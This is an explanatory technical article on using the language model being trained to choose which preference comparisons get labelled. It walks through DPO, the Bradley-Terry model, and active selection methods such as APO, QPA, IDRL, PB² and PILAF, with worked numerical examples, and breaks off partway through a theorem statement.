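# Using the language model being aligned to choose which preference comparisons get labelled

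## How a language model learns from comparisons, and where it can influence them

Developers finish training most chat models by collecting judgements of which of two answers is better, then adjusting the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. These judgements can convey qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tone of a refusal. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that one human judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. A project therefore has a labelling budget, the number of judgements it can pay for, and usually has far more candidate comparisons than its budget covers.

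The simplest way to choose which comparisons to label is to pick them at random. A growing line of research instead lets a model, often the one being trained, make part of the choice, on the theory that its state shows where another judgement would improve it most. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used uncertainty estimates to pick which responses to judge, and matched or beat ordinary datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels.

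The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. A *comparison* is a prompt with two responses, and the *annotator* judges which response is better. The annotator can be a person, but most experiments simulate one with a scoring model or another language model, which researchers can query thousands of times for very little money. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), for instance, used labels from an open scoring model with eight billion parameters. Such experiments measure how well a method recovers the simulated annotator's preferences, which are probably more consistent than those of a group of people.

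Human annotators often rate how strongly they prefer one response to another. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude that forces a choice. Training mostly discards the strength of the preference and uses only which response was preferred. The preferred response need not be correct, since one of two wrong answers to a maths question can still be better than the other.

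### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn verdicts into something a computer can optimise, nearly everyone uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

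The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. When the two rewards are estimates, their difference is called the *reward gap*. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the gap, so the prediction stays the same.

This describes people only roughly. Lambert's lecture lists the ways it fails: preferences change while people are labelling, depend on how the interface frames the question, can be circular, and have many dimensions that the model reduces to one number. That reduction makes it harder to choose what to label, because a predicted chance near one half may mean either that the model has seen too few similar comparisons or that people are split. More labels would reduce only the uncertainty that comes from too little data, which the literature calls *epistemic uncertainty*.

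### Two routes from labels to a trained policy

The older route has two stages. A team first fits a *reward model*, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per response. Fitting it means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled comparisons, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser; the loss falls as the winners' scores rise above the losers'. Then reinforcement learning takes over. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy towards higher scores. A reward model is only reliable near the kind of text it learned from, so the objective charges a price for straying from a *reference model*, the frozen model from which training started:

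$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence here is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the price.

The newer route skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective and noticed that its solution has a closed form. Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising the average of

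$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is the reference model reweighted by reward. It does not sum to one over all responses, but dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, makes it a proper distribution. What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is

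$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible because it requires summing over every response the model could write. But the two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards. The rest of the reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is the *implicit reward*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, uses its implicit rewards in the same loss that a reward model would use, and trains the policy directly on the labels.

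Rafailov and colleagues also proved that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, so the constant can be dropped. Without it, a selector can meaningfully compare the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt, but not of responses to different prompts. An implicit reward of 0.3 on one prompt and 0.1 on another does not show that the first answer is better, because the missing constants may differ.

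In *Lecture 6* of the same course, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 among the 2025 models whose recipes used DPO or a related method. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, since most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. DPO still suits research on self-guided selection, because training the policy also produces the reward estimate.

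### An example with numbers

Take the prompt "Why do cats purr?" and two short responses. Response A is "Often from contentment, but also when hurt." Response B is "Because they are happy." Suppose the two models give them these probabilities, and let $\beta$ be 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used:

| | Reference model | Policy | Ratio | Log of ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
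| Response A | 0.02 | 0.06 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 0.110 |
| Response B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.092 |

The reward gap is 0.110 + 0.092, or about 0.20, and $\sigma(0.20)$ is 0.55, so the policy's implicit reward predicts that an annotator will pick A 55% of the time. However, the policy is more likely to generate B, with probability 0.08, than A, with probability 0.06. A likely response can have a low implicit reward because the reward measures how far training has raised or lowered the response's probability relative to the starting point.

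The same probabilities give a gap of 1.01 and a predicted chance of 73% when $\beta$ is 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time), and a response's log ratio is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. If the log ratios of two long responses differ by 20, the gap is 2 and the predicted chance is 88%, even with $\beta$ at 0.1.

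After the annotator picks a response, DPO's update raises the probability of that response and lowers the probability of the other. The update's weight is the probability the policy had assigned to the opposite verdict. Here the policy had predicted A at 55%, so the weight is 0.45 if the annotator picks A and 0.55 if the annotator picks B. If the policy had predicted A at 99%, a label for A would have had a weight of 0.01 and hardly changed the policy.

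Before any preference training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every probability ratio between them is 1, every implicit reward is 0, and every predicted preference is 50%. In the first round, a selector that ranks comparisons by the policy's implicit reward gap therefore cannot distinguish between candidates, though one that uses the policy's gradients still can.

### Active learning

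Letting a model pick its own training examples is an old idea, and *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reviewed many algorithms for it. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) describes the usual loop for preference data. It starts with a model, a few labelled comparisons and a *candidate pool* of unlabelled ones. A rule gives the candidates a *selection score*, the annotator labels the highest-scoring batch, and the model trains again with that batch added to the labelled data. The loop then repeats, using the retrained model to compute new scores, until the budget runs out.

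Methods differ in their scoring rule. Uncertainty sampling favours examples where the model is least sure of its prediction, query-by-committee favours examples where several models disagree, and expected model change favours examples whose labels would change the model most. None of these rules guarantees a saving. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, a 2025 survey of language-technology researchers and practitioners, found the same complaints as a survey more than fifteen years earlier: active learning is complicated to set up, the tools are lacking, and nobody can be sure in advance that it will cut costs.

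In the textbook case, the pool of unlabelled documents or images already exists. With language models, something has to generate the responses before there is anything to compare, and the obvious choice is the policy.

### One round of collection

In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) describe a full round as an algorithm that shows most of the places where a policy can influence the comparisons. For example, a team with a budget for 1,000 labels might split them into ten rounds of 100.

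Each round starts with a set of prompts, and the current policy influences the comparisons by writing several pairs of responses to each prompt. The team could reuse responses from people or stronger models, but Lin and colleagues generate new ones every round because old responses do not improve as the policy does. Lambert's textbook likewise treats *on-policy* responses, those the current policy wrote, as the best material for preference training, though he notes that practitioners use the term loosely for responses from any model in the same family. Feng and colleagues mention schemes that draw one response from the policy and the other from the reference model. Whoever writes the responses, a kind of response that is missing from the pool cannot win a comparison.

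The next step is to rank the pool, which can be done using the policy's uncertainty. A score may apply to prompts, for example by measuring how widely the policy's answers to each one vary, or to finished pairs, by favouring those where the predicted chance that one answer is preferred is close to one half. Shen and colleagues also test the opposite rule, which picks the pairs with the largest reward gap.

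Any score that involves a reward gap needs a source of rewards, and the policy can also serve as that source. Lin and colleagues use the policy's implicit reward in this way, and argue that a selector built on a separate model cannot directly account for how the chosen data will change the policy. Supplying rewards is distinct from supplying uncertainty. The spread of a policy's answers to a prompt can be measured without a reward estimate, and a separate reward model can rank pairs that the policy wrote.

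The 100 highest-scoring comparisons then go to the annotator. In Lin and colleagues' method, the policy's influence ends there, but a policy can also influence the labels. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model picks the better of two responses according to a written principle. A team could give that job to the policy, which would save nearly all the money spent on labelling. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias, and he cites findings that models favour their own responses over those of other models. The concern is greater with DPO if the policy labels comparisons by its own implicit reward, because it always picks the response it already rated higher, and the update then widens the gap between the two ratings without any outside evidence.

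Finally, the policy trains on the new labels, then generates the responses for the next round and perhaps judges them too. This *feedback loop* lets selection follow the model's weaknesses as they change, but it can also carry a bias in one round's data into the next.

How often the model can train on new labels depends on the annotator. Feng and colleagues collected new labels after every training step in one of their settings, which is easy when the annotator is a program. Human labels take longer. Lambert describes buying preference data from a vendor in weekly batches over six weeks, and says that teams must book labelling in high-demand subjects such as mathematics weeks ahead. A method whose advantage depends on hundreds of small rounds may lose much of that advantage when labels arrive weekly.

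All the choices described so far happen before the annotator labels a comparison. Filtering happens afterwards, when a team drops some of the labelled comparisons before training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reviews the two separately, as label acquisition for DPO and filtering to stabilise reinforcement learning. A filter can use the label, for instance by discarding comparisons whose label contradicts a confident prediction, whereas a selector has to work without it. Filtering may produce a cleaner dataset or a shorter training run, but it doesn't reduce what the team spends on labels. Lambert expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches in a human-data contract for poor quality, after paying for them. Researchers can still test a selector on an old labelled dataset without buying new labels, provided they hide every label until the selector has made its choice and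 count each one they reveal against the budget.

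## Why labels are wasted when selection ignores the policy

Choosing comparisons at random spends the labelling budget on whatever the candidate pool has most of. If nearly all the prompts teach a model the same thing, nearly all the labels do too. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, proved that a policy trained this way can stay badly wrong on a rare prompt even when the annotator makes no mistakes. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the older two-stage route.)

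The proof by Das and colleagues assumes a linear reward, $r(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top \theta$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers describing a prompt and a response, and $\theta$ holds $d$ unknown weights. A random selector draws $T$ prompts, the annotator labels a pair of responses to each, and minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives an estimate of the weights. The policy then picks the response with the highest estimated reward. Its suboptimality gap is the most reward it loses on any single prompt compared with the best response. When $T$ is far below the number of prompts, there are problems where this gap very probably stays at a fixed size, whatever the labels are.

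In a 2024 draft with the same title, Das and colleagues write out such a problem. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Only the difference between the two descriptions matters, so each prompt reduces to one vector $z$:

$$z_{\text{common}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad z_{\text{odd}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad \theta^* = \alpha\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

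Of the 10,000 prompts, all but one have the common vector. The true weights $\theta^*$ point midway between the two vectors, so the better response wins by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt. The draft sets $\alpha$ at about 18.4 for this many prompts, so the reward gap is 9.2 and an annotator is very unlikely to make a mistake. With 100 random labels, there is a 98% chance that all the labels are correct and none falls on the odd prompt. The best-fitting weights of the same length as $\theta^*$ are then $(\alpha, 0)$. They rank the responses correctly on the 9,999 common prompts but give the odd one a reward gap of −9.2, so the policy strongly favours the wrong response there.

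One label on the odd prompt would have prevented this. Das and colleagues' own selector, Active Preference Optimization (APO), looks for such prompts with the selection score

$$\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{s} z_s z_s^\top$$

where the sum runs over the comparisons already chosen and $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $V$ invertible. The score falls for any direction that earlier choices have covered. With $\lambda = 1$ and one common prompt labelled, a second common prompt scores 0.71 and the odd prompt scores 0.94, so the odd prompt goes to the annotator next.

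The suboptimality gap measures only the loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss in this example is less than 0.001. The result is a strong reason to avoid random choice if rare prompts matter a great deal, for example because they are dangerous, but a weak reason if only average quality matters.

Das and colleagues also qualified their claim between versions. In the abstract of the first, posted in February 2024 as *Provably Sample Efficient RLHF via Active Preference Optimization*, they wrote that uniform choice leads to a constant gap. In the published abstract, they wrote that it "could lead" to one and restricted the claim to small budgets, since a team with more labels than prompts could label every prompt. The published version also adds the result that, for any selector, some problem leaves a gap of at least order $d/\sqrt{T}$. APO's gap is at most of order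 $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Under either bound, halving the gap takes four times as many labels.

The constant $\kappa$ is large when some verdicts are nearly certain and so carry little information. It is about 57 if the largest possible reward gap is 4. In the 10,000-prompt example it is around 100 million, so the upper bound is useless there, even though APO would reach the odd prompt within its first two labels.

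How much the linear assumption matters depends on how a team trains its reward model. Das and colleagues point out that it holds if training changes only the linear layer added on top of the language model. They concede that in practice training also changes the layers below, and they prove a looser guarantee for more general preference models.

Das and colleagues tested APO on film reviews with the small language model GPT-2. A reward model trained on the 5% of the pool that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with 10% of the labels, chosen by APO, beat the starting model 72% of the time, while a policy trained with the random 40% beat it 54% of the time. APO also did better than random choice in a second test, on chat, but the researchers had deliberately filled that pool with near-ties, where they expected random choice to do badly.

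None of this requires information about the policy. In the practical version of APO, the score depends on a fixed description of each comparison and on which comparisons have already been picked. It does not use the annotator's verdicts, so a team could compute the whole list before labelling begins. The theorem supports choosing comparisons deliberately but does not establish what the selection should aim for. APO selects comparisons to reduce uncertainty about the reward everywhere, although Das and colleagues remark that a good reward function is sufficient but not necessary for a good policy.

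### Labels that improve the reward model but not the policy

Suppose a user asks how to reset a router, and there are four possible responses. A lists the steps, B lists them and warns that a reset erases the settings, C is an insult, and D is a string of random characters. The reference model almost always gives A or B.

| | Reference probability | True reward | Estimate before the label | Estimate after the label |
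|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.000001 | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| D | 0.000001 | −2 | −3 | −2 |

The reward model is most uncertain about C and D, so a selector designed for accuracy on all responses sends that pair to the annotator, who prefers D. The label corrects the order of the two and halves the error in their reward gap, from 4 to 2. The reward model would do clearly better on a test over all four responses. But under the formula for the best policy, with $\beta = 1$, A has a probability of 71% and B 29% both before and after the label, and the chance of C or D stays below one in ten million.

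If a label on A and B had instead halved the error in their gap, B's share would have risen to 46%, closer to the 64% that the true rewards imply. The example assumes that a label on one pair does not change the estimates for the other. In a real network, the estimates for both pairs depend on shared parameters, so a label on C and D might also make the estimates for A and B more or less accurate.

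Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this waste in simulated robots, where the policy chooses movements instead of words and the annotator compares two short clips of behaviour. Many such methods draw the clips from a stored record of the robot's behaviour during training. The chosen clips can therefore show behaviour that the current policy no longer produces, a problem Hu and colleagues call "query-policy misalignment".

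In their simplest demonstration, an agent must cross a flat square from (1, 1) to (10, 10) as quickly as possible, and only eight labels are available for training. They trained it with PEBBLE, a widely used method from 2021, under three selection rules. One drew pairs at random from all the stored clips, one picked pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, and one used only recently collected clips. The first two mostly chose clips from places the current policy did not visit. The agent learned markedly better with recent clips, apparently because the resulting reward model penalised detours more strictly, even though that model could differ from the true reward.

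Hu and colleagues found the same pattern on three walking and running tasks. The movements PEBBLE normally chose for labelling had low probability under the current policy. Restricting the choice to recent clips raised that probability, and this change alone improved the robots' performance.

They explain this with an error bound. If the estimated reward is off by $\epsilon$ on average over the situations the policy visits, the resulting error in the policy's estimated long-run value is at most

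$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $\alpha$ now stands for the error that the value estimate itself adds. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, as in the paper's experiments, a reward error can grow a hundredfold, but errors in places the policy never visits do not affect the bound. The bound covers only the value of the current policy, so a different policy could still be better.

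The full method, QPA, draws comparisons at random from roughly the robot's last ten runs. It also trains more often on recent experience and cuts each labelled clip into many shorter ones, so the benchmark results do not isolate the effect of selection. The table gives mean scores and standard deviations over five runs. SURF is a rival method that uses the reward model's confident predictions as extra labels.

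| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 660 ± 129 |
| Arm, opening a drawer (% success) | 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 | 92 ± 17 |

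QPA had the highest average of the three label-trained methods on every task and budget that Hu and colleagues tabulated. The difference is large on the walking task but could easily be luck on the drawer task, where it is seven points and the spread is more than forty. Nearly all the labels came from a program that had access to the true reward, though QPA also beat PEBBLE in a small trial with 100 labels from two people.

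Hu and colleagues then tried adding some exploration by drawing 20% or 50% of the comparisons from the whole store and the rest from recent behaviour. Performance on the walking and running tasks fell. They think this happened because the store contains high-reward behaviour only by chance, so most of the extra labels go to waste. That seems right, but it limits what the test can show about exploration, because old clips mostly record what earlier, weaker policies did, and labelling them is a poor way to look for behaviour better than the current policy's.

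For language models, this problem arises mainly when the responses come from an old dataset written by other models. A team may then pay for judgements between two answers that its own model would never give. Having the policy write fresh responses every round, as Lin and colleagues do, largely avoids this.

### Asking only what separates the best candidates

A selector can also ignore some of what the policy does, because not all of it affects how the policy should change. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes are unknown. The robot has four moves, and only two routes could plausibly be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the person's opinion of cherries and pears cannot affect the choice between them. Asking about only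 the apple and the corn settles that choice with two questions instead of four.

Their method, IDRL, keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. It draws several functions from that distribution and trains a policy for each, which gives a set of plausibly best policies. From these it takes the two, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, whose difference in expected total reward is most uncertain. Finally it chooses the question $q$ whose answer $\hat{y}$ should reveal most about that difference:

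$$q^* = \arg\max_q\; I\big(\hat{G}(\pi_1) - \hat{G}(\pi_2);\ (q, \hat{y}) \mid \mathcal{D}\big)$$

$\hat{G}(\pi)$ is the current belief about a policy's expected total reward, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of answers so far, and $I$ measures how much the answer would reduce the uncertainty. A question about something both policies do equally often scores zero, no matter how uncertain its answer is.

In one experiment, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the annotator rated single clips instead of comparing pairs. After 20 ratings, IDRL's policy fell short of the best one by 2.4 points. The shortfall was 11.8 when clips were chosen at random and 13.3 when they were chosen to be most informative about the whole reward function. The order was the same for a four-legged robot, with shortfalls of 2.2, 15 and 17.2. Choosing clips to improve the reward model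 everywhere therefore did somewhat worse than choosing them at random. IDRL found far better policies without necessarily ending up with a more accurate reward model.

IDRL ran for about forty hours on each of these two robots, against two or three hours for the simpler rules, because it keeps retraining its candidate policies and does extra calculations to choose each question. Updating the candidates only once, at the start, cut the time to about twenty hours for the swimmer and ten for the four-legged robot. The resulting policies were worse than with frequent updates but still better than those from the simpler rules. On eight standard robot tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, Lindner and colleagues found that IDRL learned faster on average but did worse than random choice on a few, including a running cheetah. They also warn that a reward model fitted this way may not carry over to new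 environments. A laboratory that wants to reuse one reward model for several language models would have good reason to want more accuracy than training the first policy requires. *OPRIDE* (2026) applies the same reasoning to fixed datasets of recorded behaviour, choosing questions for what they reveal about the best policy instead of the reward function.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports experiments with Pythia and Llama 3.2 language models in which a more accurate reward model sometimes trained a worse policy in the same amount of training. This happens because a policy has little to learn from when the reward model gives about the same score to all the responses the policy actually produces, even if those scores are right. For the same reason, a less accurate reward model could sometimes train a policy faster than the true reward, and different language models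 did best with different reward models.

### Different models need different data

If the best reward model depends on the policy, the best set of comparisons might too. Lin and colleagues argue that selecting comparisons without using the model being trained assumes that every model needs the same data. APO is a strict example, since it would produce the same list of comparisons for two policies if it used the same fixed descriptions for both.

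Lin and colleagues tested the assumption while developing ActiveDPO, their gradient-based selector. They grouped the examples in a fine-tuning dataset by similarity of meaning, split it into two non-overlapping parts, and fine-tuned a copy of Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, on each part to produce Model 1 and Model 2. They made three subsets of preference data in the same way, then trained both models on each subset with DPO. One subset, Dataset 2, gave the highest win rate of the three for Model 2 and the lowest for Model 1. They suggest that each model gained most from data missing from its earlier fine-tuning.

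One real case like this is enough to refute the assumption that a single dataset is best for all models, but this result could be due to chance. If the three subsets were ranked at random for each model, there would still be a 50% chance that some subset ranked best for one model and worst for the other. Lin and colleagues describe the differences as marked, which is evidence against pure chance, but repeating the training runs with new random seeds would be a better test than the ranking.

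Two models and three subsets also can't show how often the best data differ between models, or by how much. These two models were trained on deliberately separated material, so the best data for them probably differ more than they would for two ordinary chat models. The subsets were also whole clusters of similar examples rather than examples picked by a selector. A team could respond to the finding by checking which topics its earlier fine-tuning had missed, without computing any score from the model. The experiment supports taking the model's training history into account, but it does not show whether a score computed from the model would have chosen Dataset 2 for Model 2.

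### Why present behaviour can be a poor guide

Selection can follow the current policy too closely, because training is supposed to change that policy. In the router example, C was irrelevant because the reward model already gave it a low score. If the reward model had mistakenly scored C just 1.3 points above A, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the best policy would give C about as often as A, even though C started at one in a million. A response that the policy never gives today can therefore be well worth labelling if training might make the policy produce it. So can an excellent answer that the policy has not yet learned to write, since comparing two of its usual answers won't reveal that a third kind is better.

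Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) make this objection to Hu and colleagues' method, QPA, in *PB²*, calling it overly exploitative because it refines what the agent already does at the expense of finding something better. In one of their navigation tasks, the first four labels led both QPA and their own method to favour the wrong corner of the map. After 20 labels, QPA was still stuck there, while their method had found a way to the high-reward region.

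The PB² method trains three agents at once. One maximises the estimated reward. The other two earn a bonus for behaving in recognisably different ways, but only while their estimated reward stays within 10% of the first agent's. The annotator compares clips from all three, so the comparisons cover a wider range of behaviour without including behaviour the reward model already rates as poor.

This approach tended to score better when labels were very scarce, but not in every test. On a flat navigation task with four labels, PB² scored −211 and QPA −406, where higher is better. With ten labels, QPA was slightly ahead, at −112 against −127. PEBBLE also beat QPA at four, six and eight labels, whereas in Hu and colleagues' navigation example, recent clips clearly helped with eight labels. In a maze, PB² had the lowest average of the five methods at eight labels and the highest at 20. Driss and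 colleagues ran each setting only five times and the results vary widely, so the exact crossover points are unreliable.

PB² and QPA performed about equally on robot locomotion when the simulated annotator gave perfect labels. But when Driss and colleagues made the annotator answer at random whenever two clips were within 10% of each other in true reward, PB² scored around 750 on a walking task and QPA scored around 400. Recent clips from a single policy tend to look alike, so people find them hard to compare. Two answers that a language model samples for the same prompt can be just as hard to tell apart.

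*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) proposes changing the source of comparisons during training. Early on, the language model trains on varied responses to learn broadly what the annotator prefers. Later, it trains on high-quality responses, which refine it where the reward is already high. The method decides when to switch using a measurement made during training, which relies on a model of the annotator's preferences. If that preference model is weak or biased, the switch may come at the wrong time for learning what real people prefer.

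## The policy as author of the responses being compared

An annotator can judge only responses that already exist, so the model that writes them limits which comparisons are available before anyone computes a selection score. Suppose a policy produces an unusually good kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts, and a team samples two answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The chance that the candidate pool contains at least one such answer is about 18%. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) concludes that preference training on fresh responses stays limited by what the model produces, and mostly reshapes its existing behaviour.

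### Ways to generate a pair

The usual method samples both responses from the current policy. This takes little compute, and the labels apply to text the model actually writes, but a confident policy often gives nearly the same answer twice. Another option takes one response from the policy and one from the reference model. A third has the policy write several responses, often eight, and pairs the best with the worst. Labelling costs more if the annotator ranks them all, so Feng and colleagues also tested a version that ranks them by implicit reward and sends only the top and bottom responses to the annotator.

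A team can also vary the policy it samples from. Feng and colleagues note that Anthropic drew responses from different stages of training for an early Claude model, and that Meta varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, for Llama 2. Neither company explained its choices in detail. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) describe an algorithm that adds random noise to the estimated reward, more where the labels leave it uncertain, and trains a new policy on the result. The annotator then compares behaviour from the new policy with behaviour from the previous one. They proved that the total reward lost over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. But the basic algorithm trains a policy for every comparison, which would take a great deal of computation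 with a language model.

The table lists the resources one comparison requires, as Feng and colleagues count them. Their own method, PILAF, uses altered policies that need no extra training.

| How the pair is made | Generation cost | Responses judged |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the policy | 2 | 2 |
| One from the policy, one from the reference model | 2 | 2 |
| Best and worst of eight, ranked by the annotator | 8 | 8 |
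| Best and worst of eight, ranked by implicit reward | 8 | 2 |
| PILAF | 3 on average | 2 |

### Why ordinary sampling can mislead the policy

PILAF (policy-interpolated learning for aligned feedback) addresses a mismatch between the goal of training and the loss used in DPO. Training should raise $J$, the usual KL-penalised objective computed with the true reward. Nobody can observe the true reward, so DPO lowers a loss on predicted verdicts instead.

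For a pair of responses, let $\Delta^*$ be the true reward gap and $\hat\Delta$ the gap in the policy's implicit reward. When both responses come from the policy, the directions in which the two objectives push the policy's parameters are

$$\nabla J = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta^* - \hat\Delta)\,\nabla\hat\Delta\big], \qquad -\nabla L = \mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\hat\Delta))\,\nabla\hat\Delta\big]$$

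where $L$ is the DPO loss. Both move the implicit gap towards the true one. But $J$ weights each pair by the error in the gap, while the loss weights it by the error in the predicted probability. The logistic function is almost flat at large gaps, so a big error there barely affects the loss.

This can reverse the direction of training. Take two equally common pairs, and a parameter that raises both implicit gaps by the same amount:

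| | Implicit gap | True gap | Error in the gap | Error in the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0 | 1 | +1 | +0.23 |
| Second pair | 4 | 2 | −2 | −0.10 |
| Total | | | −1 | +0.13 |

The true objective calls for lowering the parameter, but the DPO loss raises it.

For small errors, the error in the probability is about $\sigma'(\hat\Delta)$ times the error in the gap, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. Sampling each pair $1/\sigma'(\hat\Delta)$ times as often would therefore cancel the distortion. That factor has a convenient form:

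$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(\hat\Delta)} = 2 + e^{\hat\Delta} + e^{-\hat\Delta}$$

The 2 corresponds to ordinary pairs from the policy. The exponentials correspond to pairs with one response from each of two altered policies, which Feng and colleagues describe as optimistic and conservative:

$$\pi^+ \propto \pi\, e^{\hat r}, \qquad \pi^- \propto \pi\, e^{-\hat r}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Its exponential is $(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^\beta$, so both altered policies are products of powers of the policy and the reference model:

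$$\pi^+ \propto \pi^{1+\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-\beta}, \qquad \pi^- \propto \pi^{1-\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}$$

The optimistic policy goes further in the direction training has already taken, and the conservative one goes part of the way back to the reference model.

Suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimistic policy's weights are $0.8^2/0.5 = 1.28$ and $0.2^2/0.5 = 0.08$, which normalize to about 0.94 and 0.06. The conservative policy raises $\pi$ to the power of zero, so it equals the reference model. Drawing one response from each of these altered policies gives two different responses 50% of the time, compared with 32% for two draws from the policy itself, so fewer comparisons are wasted on identical responses.

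With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the same calculation gives (0.82, 0.18) and (0.78, 0.22), which are hardly different from the policy. The change matters more in real responses, because small shifts at each token add up over hundreds of tokens.

### PILAF's sampling steps and its guarantee

The exact scheme chooses between ordinary and altered pairs with a probability that depends on the prompt, and weights each prompt's loss to match. In the example with $\beta$ at 1, it would use the altered pair 58% of the time. Computing that probability requires a sum over every possible response, so the practical version uses a fair coin and drops the weights:

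1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. For each prompt, flip the coin. On heads, sample both responses from the current policy. On tails, sample one from the optimistic policy and one from the conservative policy.
3. Have the annotator pick the better response in each pair.
4. Update the policy with the DPO loss, then start again.

The program generates each token of an altered response by combining the logits of the policy and the reference model, which are the raw scores behind their next-token probabilities. The optimistic version uses $(1+\beta)$ times the policy's logits minus $\beta$ times the reference model's, and the conservative version uses $(1-\beta)$ times the policy's plus $\beta$ times the reference model's. This token-by-token method only approximates the formulas for whole responses. It adds no new setting to tune, since $\beta$ is already part of the training objective.

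Theorem 4.1 in the paper by Feng and colleagues concerns the exact scheme:

$$\nabla L = -\frac{\beta}{\bar Z}\,\nabla J + T_2$$

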